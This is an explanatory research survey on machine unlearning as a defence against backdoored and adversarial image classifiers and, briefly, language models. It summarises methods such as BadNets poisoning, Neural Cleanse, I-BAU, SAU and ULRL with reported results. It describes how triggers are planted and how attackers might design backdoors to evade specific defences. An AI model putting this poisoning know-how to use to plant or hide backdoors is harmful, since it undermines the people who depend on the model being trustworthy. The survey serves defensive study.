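# Machine unlearning as a defence against backdoor and adversarial attacks, from image classifiers to large language models

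## What are backdoors, adversarial examples and machine unlearning?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data or shows a certain behaviour. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace most of the early work to privacy law, particularly the European "right to be forgotten". Researchers have also proposed unlearning as a security tool. If an attacker has corrupted a model, its owner might be able to remove the corruption without retraining it from scratch.

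Image classifiers and large language models are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its errors with a formula called the loss, and uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A large language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text.

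Attackers can make a neural network give wrong answers by corrupting its training, which creates a backdoor, or by altering its input without changing the network. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoors in *BadNets*, and much later work copies their demonstration. They considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks it only on ordinary test images.

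Their simplest version uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacker copies some of the training images, brightens one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changes its label, for example from 1 to 5. The altered copies are called poisoned samples, and the bright patch is called the trigger. No clean digit has a bright pixel in that corner, so the patch perfectly predicts the false label, and the network learns to use it during training.

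Gu and colleagues tried the single-pixel attack on all 90 pairs of true digit and attacker's chosen digit. The backdoored networks classified over 99.9% of images with the bright pixel as the attacker's digit. Their error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a customer who tests on clean images sees nothing wrong. In a second test, on US traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

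Some of the damage also carried over to a new task. After its final layers were retrained on Swedish signs, the network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A few groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, which made the cause easy to find. This suggests that at least this simple kind of backdoor sits in a small part of the network, which is encouraging for attempts to remove it.

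### Adversarial examples

An attacker can make an adversarial example without access to training, so even a network that an honest developer trained on clean data can be vulnerable. The attacker changes an ordinary input at test time, usually by less than a person would notice, so that the network gets it wrong. The usual method follows the gradient, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. A related attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

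Researchers disagree about why networks that nobody has tampered with are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the weakness to what networks learn from good data. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst permitted change δ to each image. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up features that predict the label very well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

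Their best evidence comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose a new class for each image at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. To a person the resulting set looks mislabelled throughout, but a new network trained on it did well on the ordinary test photographs, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

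Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept this but show that it is incomplete. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image also changed the copies' outputs. An image that fools only the attacked network exploits a flaw specific to that network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when the perturbation was very small, but predictive features dominated as it grew. Bugs are also easier to undo. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured examples designed not to transfer to the copies, the attacked network returned to the true label about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

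A backdoor comes from particular training examples that should never have been there, so a defender can hope to find them and make the model unlearn them. Brittle features come from correct images with correct labels, and bugs are accidents of one training run. In both cases the defender has no batch of bad examples to remove, and must either find something else to remove or use adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

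### Removing data and removing behaviour

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the field its name, and security was one of its motivations. An attacker who adds crafted samples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware. Deleting the samples and retraining fixes this, but retraining one JavaScript malware detector took more than a day, during which it stayed vulnerable. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that it depended on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget a sample, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and updated the model, which took less than a second.

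Deep networks do not reduce to a few sums. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, point out how hard it is to trace one example's effect on the weights. Researchers therefore define successful unlearning by comparison with retraining. The training data is D, the part to remove is the forget set F, and the rest is the retain set. Exact unlearning must produce models with the same probability distribution as training from scratch on the retain set. The definition uses distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights.

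Retraining without the forget set meets this definition automatically, since data that were absent from a training run cannot have influenced its result. That is why it serves as the usual standard. It is also very expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made it cheaper by splitting the data into separate shards, training one model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted item. Most methods for large networks settle for approximate unlearning, a cheaper update that should land close to the retrained model. A common way to define "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set R of possible models,

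Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure produced the model.

A model that has perfectly unlearned an image may still classify it correctly, because a model retrained without that image would often do so too. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the circles, because the remaining data contains many others, and fails only on the star. Poor performance on the forget set is therefore weak evidence of unlearning. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) add in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that the right score depends on what the model is asked to forget. A retrained model should fail on the forget set if it was an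 entire class, but do roughly as well as before if it was a few random clean images.

"Unlearning" can also mean removing a behaviour or a body of knowledge, whichever data it came from. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) defines the task this way for language models. The forget set then consists of examples of the unwanted capability, which the model need not have trained on. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, similarly distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs. Researchers still disagree about the terms. Triantafillou and colleagues want to keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour and to call the removal of particular examples "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want nearly the reverse, with "machine unlearning" reserved for matching a model retrained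 without the forget set, which must be precisely specified. Papers on backdoors use the word in both senses, so readers have to check which one an experiment tested.

The difference matters in practice because a method can achieve either goal and miss the other. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted the BadNets patch in 500 CIFAR-10 training images and supposed that the developer had found only some of them. They retrained from scratch without the images found, which by definition removes those images' influence completely. Retraining had no effect on the backdoor unless the developer had found at least 80% of the 500, because the remaining images were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. They use the term "corrective unlearning" for the task of undoing manipulation when only part of the manipulated data is known.

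The opposite failure, suppressing a behaviour without removing the influence of the data behind it, is just as easy to produce. Yoon and colleagues observe that if a developer must remove the influence of mathematical reasoning examples that the model should never have trained on, the developer could teach the model to refuse those particular questions. The model would then score well on a test of forgetting but keep the general skill it learned from the examples. This may matter less to someone defending against a backdoor. If the model reliably ignores the white patch, any remaining influence of the poisoned images hardly matters unless it makes the backdoor easy to restore. The goals of removing the data's influence and removing the behaviour coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, which for a backdoor means every poisoned sample.

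### The basic operations

Nearly all approximate methods draw on the same few operations. The mildest is fine-tuning on the retain set, which continues ordinary training without the forget set and relies on the network forgetting what is no longer reinforced. This does not directly remove what the network learned from the unwanted data, so the network may keep anything the remaining examples do not contradict.

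Gradient ascent updates the weights to directly raise the loss on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. It does nothing to protect the rest of the model, and in one set of CIFAR-10 tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues it left accuracy at 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes.

SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, adds that protection by distillation, in which one network trains on the outputs of another. A copy of the model starts out identical to the original, then moves away from the original's outputs on the forget set and stays close to them on the retain set. It minimises

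α · (distance from original on retain set) + γ · (loss on retain set) − (distance from original on forget set),

where α and γ set the balance, and it alternates between passes over the two sets because doing both at once made training unstable.

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which adjusts a model's weights without further training. SSD uses Fisher information to estimate how much each weight matters to the forget set and how much it matters to the training data as a whole. If a weight's importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the whole training data by more than a chosen factor, SSD shrinks the weight, and it shrinks weights with higher ratios more. The method suits a backdoor that depends on a few specialised weights, like those in the BadNets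 sign classifier.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

Three metrics appear throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still gets right after a specified adversarial attack perturbs them.

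Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into four classes, and an attacker has given it a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a white patch as "speed limit". The test set has 200 photographs, 50 from each class. To measure the ASR, the tester adds the patch to the 150 photographs that do not show speed-limit signs, since the other 50 would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing. To measure robust accuracy, the tester perturbs all 200, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The defender then runs an unlearning method, and the tester repeats both measurements.

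| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 188 of 200 = 94% | 186 of 200 = 93% |
| ASR of the backdoor | 144 of 150 = 96% | 3 of 150 = 2% |
| Robust accuracy | 30 of 200 = 15% | 32 of 200 = 16% |

In this invented case, the backdoor is almost gone, but the model is as vulnerable to adversarial examples as it was before. Someone who reported only the ASR could call the model "robust to attack", and a reader might think that covered both kinds of attack.

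Even a model that never had a backdoor will mistake a few patched signs for speed limits, so the fair baseline is that model's ASR, not zero. A low ASR also doesn't show whether the model classifies patched signs correctly. If only 120 of the 150 patched signs now get their true class, the attacker no longer controls the model's predictions, but the patch still causes errors on a fifth of the signs. Goel and colleagues therefore measure the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly.

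A robust accuracy figure means little unless we know the attack and its strength. Crawford and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training on images that other researchers had stripped of brittle features. Against perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, robust accuracy was 61.6% with adversarial training and 2.0% without it.

### What the defender has, and what a defence must show

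Experiments on backdoors differ enormously in what they hand to the defender, and a result from a generous setting may not hold in a poorer one. For the white patch, the possibilities are roughly these:

- Every poisoned sample. The defender could simply retrain, so the only question is cost. Pawelczyk and colleagues test this case and allow each method up to 10% of the computing that the original training used.
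- Some of the poisoned samples. A developer who inspects a random slice of the data might end up here. The rest of the poison is still in the retain set, and any method that trains on the retain set trains on it again.
- The trigger. The defender can stamp the patch on other images and so make a forget set to order. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) treats this as a common assumption in unlearning studies, for cases where someone has already identified the attack.
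- A few clean samples and no knowledge of the trigger. The same paper covers this case too. The defender can fine-tune and can check clean accuracy, but has no way to measure the ASR directly.
- Only the model. Someone who downloads a network without its training data has the weights and nothing to train on, apart from whatever data they can collect or generate.

In published tests, experimenters plant the backdoor themselves, so they can report an exact attack success rate (ASR) even for a method whose users would never know that rate.

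Whatever the defender starts with, a convincing defence has to lower the ASR, or raise robust accuracy if the attack is adversarial, while preserving clean accuracy. Neither figure is enough alone. The road-sign classifier could reach an ASR of zero by labelling every picture "stop", but its clean accuracy would be 25%.

The defence should also hold up against an attacker who knows about it and plans around it. Goel and colleagues did not test this, and ask for attacks designed with the unlearning method in mind. In their experiments, SSD removed the effect of the BadNets patch with only a tenth of the poisoned images known, though the model lost some accuracy. SSD failed completely when labels had been swapped between cats and dogs, a manipulation whose effect seemed to be spread over many weights. These results suggest that an attacker who expects SSD would try to spread the backdoor over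 many weights too.

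## How is a backdoor unlearned from an image classifier when the trigger is unknown?

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually has only the weights and perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand clean images, with no poisoned samples to use as a forget set. They do not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, or which class it makes the model predict.

Most defences against an unknown trigger search for a change to the input that makes the model misclassify clean images. This change may be the trigger or something close to it, so they then train the model to ignore it. Fewer methods look for the backdoor in the model's weights.

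### Reconstructing the trigger

An influential early method came in 2019 from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. They start from the fact that a backdoor has to work on any image. In a clean network, it would take a large patch to turn every stop sign, yield sign and no-entry sign into a speed-limit sign. In a backdoored network, a patch no larger than the attacker's trigger is enough. Write d(t) for the size of the smallest patch that sends images of every other class to class t. If the attacker has planted a trigger T that leads to class t, then

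d(t) ≤ |T| ≪ d(i) for every class i without a backdoor.

The left inequality is true by definition, because the trigger is itself a patch that makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen label. The right inequality is an assumption, based on the attacker's need for a small trigger to avoid notice.

The defender does not know t, so Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery*, give the general form of the search:

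minimise over m and z: the sum over clean images x of L(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·z)) + λ·R(z, m).

The mask m selects the pixels to overwrite, and z holds their new values. The loss L is low when the network f puts the stamped images in class t. R penalises large patches, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A network with 43 classes yields 43 candidate patches, one per class. Wang and colleagues count the pixels in each patch and run an outlier test. If one patch is far smaller than the rest, they treat it as the trigger and its class as the attacker's target.

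To unlearn the trigger, the defender stamps the recovered patch on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them. The search finds the smallest patch that triggers the backdoor, so the recovered patch may look somewhat different from the attacker's.

*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) introduced BAERASER, which follows the same two steps as Neural Cleanse. It first learns a distribution of possible triggers. It then uses gradient ascent to raise the loss for classifying triggered images as the attacker's class, whereas Neural Cleanse lowers the loss for classifying them correctly. According to the 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning*, a penalty that BAERASER adjusts during training limits the damage that gradient ascent does to the rest of the network. BAERASER lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 99% on average across three attacks and four datasets.

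With gradient ascent, the defender also has to guess when to stop, because they cannot measure the ASR. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* tested gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Ascent on images with the real trigger removed the backdoor well at first but became unstable with more training. With a reconstructed trigger, it often removed much of the clean accuracy along with the backdoor. The paper's own method, TBAR, estimates the direction in which the backdoor moved the weights and subtracts it. Its results remained stable with more training.

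Reconstruction also depends on assumptions that an attacker can break. Neural Cleanse needs most classes to be free of backdoors because its outlier test uses them for comparison. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 network classify each triggered image as the class after its true one, so all ten classes were targets. Neural Cleanse lowered the backdoor's ASR only from 85.0% to 82.9%. When they planted seven triggers, each targeting a different class, Neural Cleanse found none of them.

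Other attackers don't use patches. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, points out that existing searches assume a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in the picture's style. Even for ordinary patches, Chang and colleagues' 2024 method requires the defender to know the trigger's approximate size.

### One perturbation for every image

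Zeng and colleagues do without the search for a target class. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), treats the whole task as one optimisation problem. Given n clean images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

The inner maximum is the highest average loss that a single perturbation δ, added to every image, can cause. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights until that perturbation does little harm. The search for δ raises the loss on the correct labels because the defender does not know which wrong label the attacker wants. The only constraint on δ is the size limit C, so the method can in principle handle several triggers and several target classes.

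Adversarial training solves a similar problem but picks a new δ for each image. A shared δ gives the network less to learn, and Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. The error on unseen triggered images can exceed the error on the n clean images by at most a term proportional to 1/√n. The matching bound for adversarial examples has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of values in an input. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. These are upper bounds for much simpler models, but they suggest why a few clean images might be enough to remove a backdoor but not to make a network resist adversarial examples.

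The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst δ and updating the weights against it. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a BadNets model, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it differed widely between runs. They give two reasons. First, the standard algorithm for finding a shared perturbation adds up perturbations made for individual images, and these can cancel out. Second, alternation treats δ as fixed while it updates the weights, which gives the right gradient if δ is exactly the worst perturbation, but in practice the search stops before finding it.

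For example, let the loss be H = θδ − δ²/2, where δ is the perturbation and the single weight θ is 2. The worst perturbation is δ = 2, and the worst-case loss, θ²/2, rises at a rate of 2 as θ grows. If the search for the worst perturbation stops at δ = 1, the loss with δ fixed there rises at a rate of only 1, so the update to the weight is half as large as it should be.

The implicit hypergradient adds the part that alternation leaves out, which is the effect of the weights on the loss through δ:

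total gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ, with dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

In the example, ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 1 and dδ/dθ = 1, so the correction is 1 and the total is 2, which is the true value. For a real network, I-BAU approximates the second formula with a few rounds of an iterative solver, without computing the inverse.

The correction is exact in the example because the loss is quadratic in δ. In general, the formula for dδ/dθ holds only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and there the correction is zero too. I-BAU therefore uses the formula at points where it is not valid. Zeng and colleagues justify this by noting that other second-order methods tolerate rough estimates of curvature. Their convergence proof assumes convexity, which deep networks lack, so the support for using I-BAU on these networks comes from experiments.

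Those experiments covered eleven attacks, seven in the main tests and four in an appendix, including three whose triggers are not a fixed pattern added to the image. The main tests poisoned 20% of the training data and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, the seven attacks with a single target class started with an ASR of at least 98%. I-BAU reduced this to between 3.4% and 18.3%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing, while clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82% and 84%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, I-BAU reduced the ASR of every attack to 5.2% or less, and clean accuracy rose slightly. I-BAU also reduced the ASR of the attack on all ten CIFAR-10 classes to 10.5%, but clean accuracy fell by six points.

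In the best-known result, the defender had only 100 clean images, and I-BAU cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 4.0% while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the backdoor intact, and two other methods removed it but reduced clean accuracy to 69.5% and 36.1%. These results come from one attack, a watermark-like trigger, on one dataset. I-BAU took an average of 6.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on GTSRB, compared with 385 and 1,865 for Neural Cleanse, which repeats its search for every class.

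A defender should expect somewhat worse results than these. The speed test measured the time until the ASR fell below 20%. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen as far as that of the most effective rival. Both choices depend on knowing the ASR, which a defender cannot measure without the trigger.

### Shared adversarial examples

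I-BAU looks for a single perturbation, so it is not guaranteed to work against triggers that differ from image to image. WaNet, for instance, warps each picture slightly, and the Input-Aware attack trains a second network to make a new trigger for every picture. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore returns to a separate perturbation for each image and uses the original backdoored model to decide which perturbations matter.

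They begin by relating two risks, both measured on clean images from outside the target class. Backdoor risk is the share of images that the trigger sends to the target class, in other words the ASR. Adversarial risk is the share that some permitted perturbation, chosen separately for each image, sends to any wrong class. If the change made by the trigger is among the permitted perturbations, then

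backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk.

Any trigger that succeeds is a change an adversary could have chosen, so a network with no adversarial risk from changes of a given size has no working backdoor of that size. A network with no such backdoor can still have adversarial risk, as a classifier with two inputs shows.

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x + 4t, where x is an ordinary feature and t is the presence of a trigger, and chooses the target class when the score is above 0. It correctly classifies an image with x = −1 and t = 0, which scores −2, but adding the trigger (t = 1) raises the score to 2 and the attack succeeds. If unlearning cuts the weight on t from 4 to 1, the triggered image scores −1 and the backdoor no longer works. However, an adversary who can move the clean image the same distance in any direction can still reach the target class. The score rises fastest along the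 direction (2, 1), by √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance, so a perturbation of length 1 raises it from −2 to about 0.24. Unlearning does help a little, since the shortest successful perturbation grows from about 0.45 to 0.89. But even with no weight on t, the boundary would be only 1 unit away.

Adversarial training on the clean images would reduce both risks, but most of the perturbations it trains against have nothing to do with the backdoor, and it lowers clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues focus instead on shared adversarial examples, which the original model and the repaired model put in the same wrong class. If the trigger worked on an image before the repair and still works after it, both models put the triggered image in the attacker's class, so it is a shared example. For an image on which the trigger originally worked, a perturbation that fools only the repaired model, or that leads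 the two models to different wrong classes, cannot be a working trigger. Counting only shared examples for these images, and all adversarial examples for the rest, gives a quantity that lies between the two risks.

This tighter bound can still overstate the danger. In the two-input classifier, the perturbation of length 1 also fools the original model, so its score is about 1.6. SAU would keep training against this shared adversarial example after the trigger stopped working.

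SAU makes a copy of the backdoored model and then repeats two stages. It first takes five gradient steps on a batch of clean images to find perturbations that fool both models and keep their outputs similar. It then updates the copy using the ordinary loss on the clean images plus a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the copy gives to the original's wrong answer on the perturbed images. The penalty shrinks as the copy moves away from that answer, even if its new answer is also wrong.

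Wei and colleagues tested each step of SAU by replacing it with its counterpart in ordinary adversarial training. They used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Against a Blended attack, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture, full SAU left an ASR of 0.02% and a clean accuracy of 51.5%, compared with 38.0% and 46.4% for ordinary adversarial training. With SAU's update but ordinary adversarial examples, the ASR was 69.2%, so removing the backdoor depends on the choice of examples. With shared examples but the ordinary update, the ASR was low, but clean accuracy fell to 38.4%.

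In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the defence had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. SAU reduced the average ASR across seven attacks to 2.5% on PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network, and to 3.9% on VGG19, an older design. The next best method on VGG19, I-BAU, left an average of 44.5%. SAU failed in some tests with 5% poisoning. It left an ASR of 73.5% on VGG19 against an attack that adds a faint wave pattern, and 44.3% on Tiny ImageNet against a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

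SAU also failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, though it worked on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute this to SAU's limit of 0.2 on the change to any pixel value. WaNet's largest change averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because SAU easily removed the BadNets backdoor, even though a white BadNets patch on a dark corner also changes pixels by far more than 0.2, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The inequality between the two risks does not apply to the BadNets patch, so SAU must have removed that backdoor for another reason, perhaps because smaller perturbations exploit the same shortcut.

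SAU's penalty does not measure whether triggered images get their correct labels, so SAU can achieve a low ASR and still leave many of them misclassified. With VGG19 on GTSRB, it cut the Input-Aware attack's ASR to 0.01% with clean accuracy at 96.5%, but the network classified only 11.3% of the triggered signs correctly. I-BAU left a higher ASR of 10.1% in the same test, but the network classified 72.1% of the triggered signs correctly. A defender who cares about all errors might reasonably prefer I-BAU here. The problem was much smaller with PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the network classified 79.7% of triggered images correctly on average after SAU.

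### Finding the backdoor in the weights

Unlearning can also help expose a backdoor by deliberately damaging the model. According to the survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) makes a network unlearn a few clean images, lets it recover on the same images, and prunes the neurons that this process identifies as part of the backdoor.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) applies the idea to the last layer of the network, which has one neuron per class. Its method, ULRL, runs gradient ascent on the clean images until the network classifies fewer than 20% of them correctly. It then flags any last-layer neuron whose weights have moved far more than is typical, and restores the network's original weights.

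Min and colleagues hypothesise that gradient ascent on clean images strengthens the backdoor because a stronger shortcut into the attacker's class is an easy way to raise the loss on images of every other class. They support this with examples. The hypothesis also requires the backdoor to sit in a small number of neurons, a condition they include in their definition of a backdoor.

In the repair phase, ULRL gives the flagged neurons new random weights and fine-tunes the whole network on the clean images. It minimises

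loss on clean images + α · Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ_original),

where the sum runs over the flagged neurons and cos is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's new and old weights. The second term pushes the new weights to point away from the old ones, so that fine-tuning does not rebuild the shortcut.

The running example is a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor that leads to class 0. Ascent flagged neurons 0 and 6, with scores of 23.2 and 12.4 against a threshold of 3.5. Resetting them changed 1,026 of the network's millions of parameters. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 28.1% after three passes of fine-tuning and to 0.5% by the eighth, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.4%. Class 6 was not the attacker's target, so the flag on neuron 6 may have been a false alarm, though it did little harm.

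With clean images equal to 1% of the training data, ULRL reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on PreAct-ResNet18 to 1.2% across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and to zero across nine on Tiny ImageNet. It did less well on VGG19, where the CIFAR-10 average was 12.7% and one attack still succeeded 36.9% of the time. ULRL also needs more clean data than the 100 images in I-BAU's result. With 50 or 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, it could not reliably find the right neurons, and several of the subtler attacks survived.

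The averages make ULRL look better than it is, for two reasons. Its average gain of 4.6 points in clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet comes entirely from one model, which an attack had left with a clean accuracy of 2.0%. On the other eight models, ULRL lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Min and colleagues also chose different learning rates and values of α for different datasets and networks. They suggest a higher learning rate for the attacks that survived, but a defender would have no way to identify those attacks.

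### Why the rankings disagree

I-BAU's results vary more than any other method's. The table gives its ASR against the same simple attack, the BadNets patch, in three papers. The poisoning rate was 20% in the first row and 10% in the others.

| Tested by | Dataset and network | Clean images | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small VGG | 5,000 | 12.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 2,500 | 1.2% |
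| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 2,500 | 25.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5,000 | 98.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet18 | 500 | 0% |
| Min and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 1,000 | 99.5% |

The figure was 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet with VGG19 and 5% poisoning. The dataset seems to matter most, since Wei and colleagues got 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on Tiny ImageNet with the same network and poisoning rate. Zeng and colleagues had tested only CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

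The most likely cause of I-BAU's failure on Tiny ImageNet is its search for the shared perturbation. The search accepts any perturbation that raises the average loss, whether or not it pushes images towards the attacker's class. The network classifies only 56% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly before unlearning, so many perturbations may raise the loss without resembling the trigger, and training against those would not remove the backdoor. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses a separate perturbation for each image, cut the ASR to 2.5% on the same dataset and network, so a search could find the backdoor. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because I-BAU completely removed the same backdoor on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

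Poor settings may also explain the failure. Both teams that found it ran the version of I-BAU in BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, so their results do not independently confirm each other. Wei and colleagues discuss the failures on WaNet but not this one. Rerunning I-BAU on Tiny ImageNet with a larger perturbation limit and more rounds would help show whether the method or its configuration is at fault.

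Configuration clearly matters for other defences. Several of the CIFAR-10 models in the two later papers have the same starting accuracy and ASR to two decimal places, so both teams evidently attacked and repaired the same BackdoorBench models. They got very different results:

| Defence and attack | ASR in Wei and colleagues (2,500 clean images) | ASR in Min and colleagues (500 clean images) |
|---|---|---|
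| Fine-pruning, BadNets | 57.1% | 1.1% |
| Fine-pruning, Blended | 99.3% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, Blended | 84.9% | 5.3% |
| I-BAU, low-frequency trigger | 21.8% | 87.7% |

Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images seldom activate and then fine-tunes the network, did far better with a fifth of the data. This is hard to explain except by differences in settings. Wei and colleagues partly explain the difference for adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. By default, BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold using results on the test set, which a real defender does not have, so Wei and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance.

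Neural Cleanse's averages are hard to interpret because it returns the model unchanged if its outlier test finds nothing. On PreAct-ResNet18, this happened with five of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks at 5% poisoning, yet its average attack success rate on GTSRB at 10% poisoning was 1.6%. According to the Neural Cleanse code page, wrong configurations have led to poor detection and removal.

Each of these papers ranks its own method first or close to it, and their rankings otherwise have little in common. SAU and ULRL have the strongest published averages on the larger datasets, but neither paper tests the other's method. The 2025 results for TBAR do not show which method is best for these classifiers, because they come from CLIP. All the figures describe the model right after the repair, before any further training that might bring the backdoor back.

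They also describe attackers who did not plan for the defence, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. An attacker who expected Neural Cleanse could target most of the classes, and one who expected SAU could use a warp that changes pixels by more than SAU's limit. The natural choice against ULRL, as against SSD, would be to spread the backdoor out.

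## Does unlearning the poisoned training data remove the attack?

A developer who trained a model usually still has the training data, including the poisoned samples. If they can find those samples, they can use them as a forget set without having to guess what the trigger looks like. Whether unlearning them removes the attack depends on how many of the poisoned samples they find and on how the attack works.

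### Catching the poison during training

Li, Koren and colleagues found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) that networks learn poisoned samples unusually fast. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell gradually. A trigger always comes with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

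Li and colleagues found that deleting every image that has a low loss after a few passes does not work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), first widens the gap between clean and poisoned images and then unlearns the suspects. In the first stage, each image contributes

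sign(L − γ) · L

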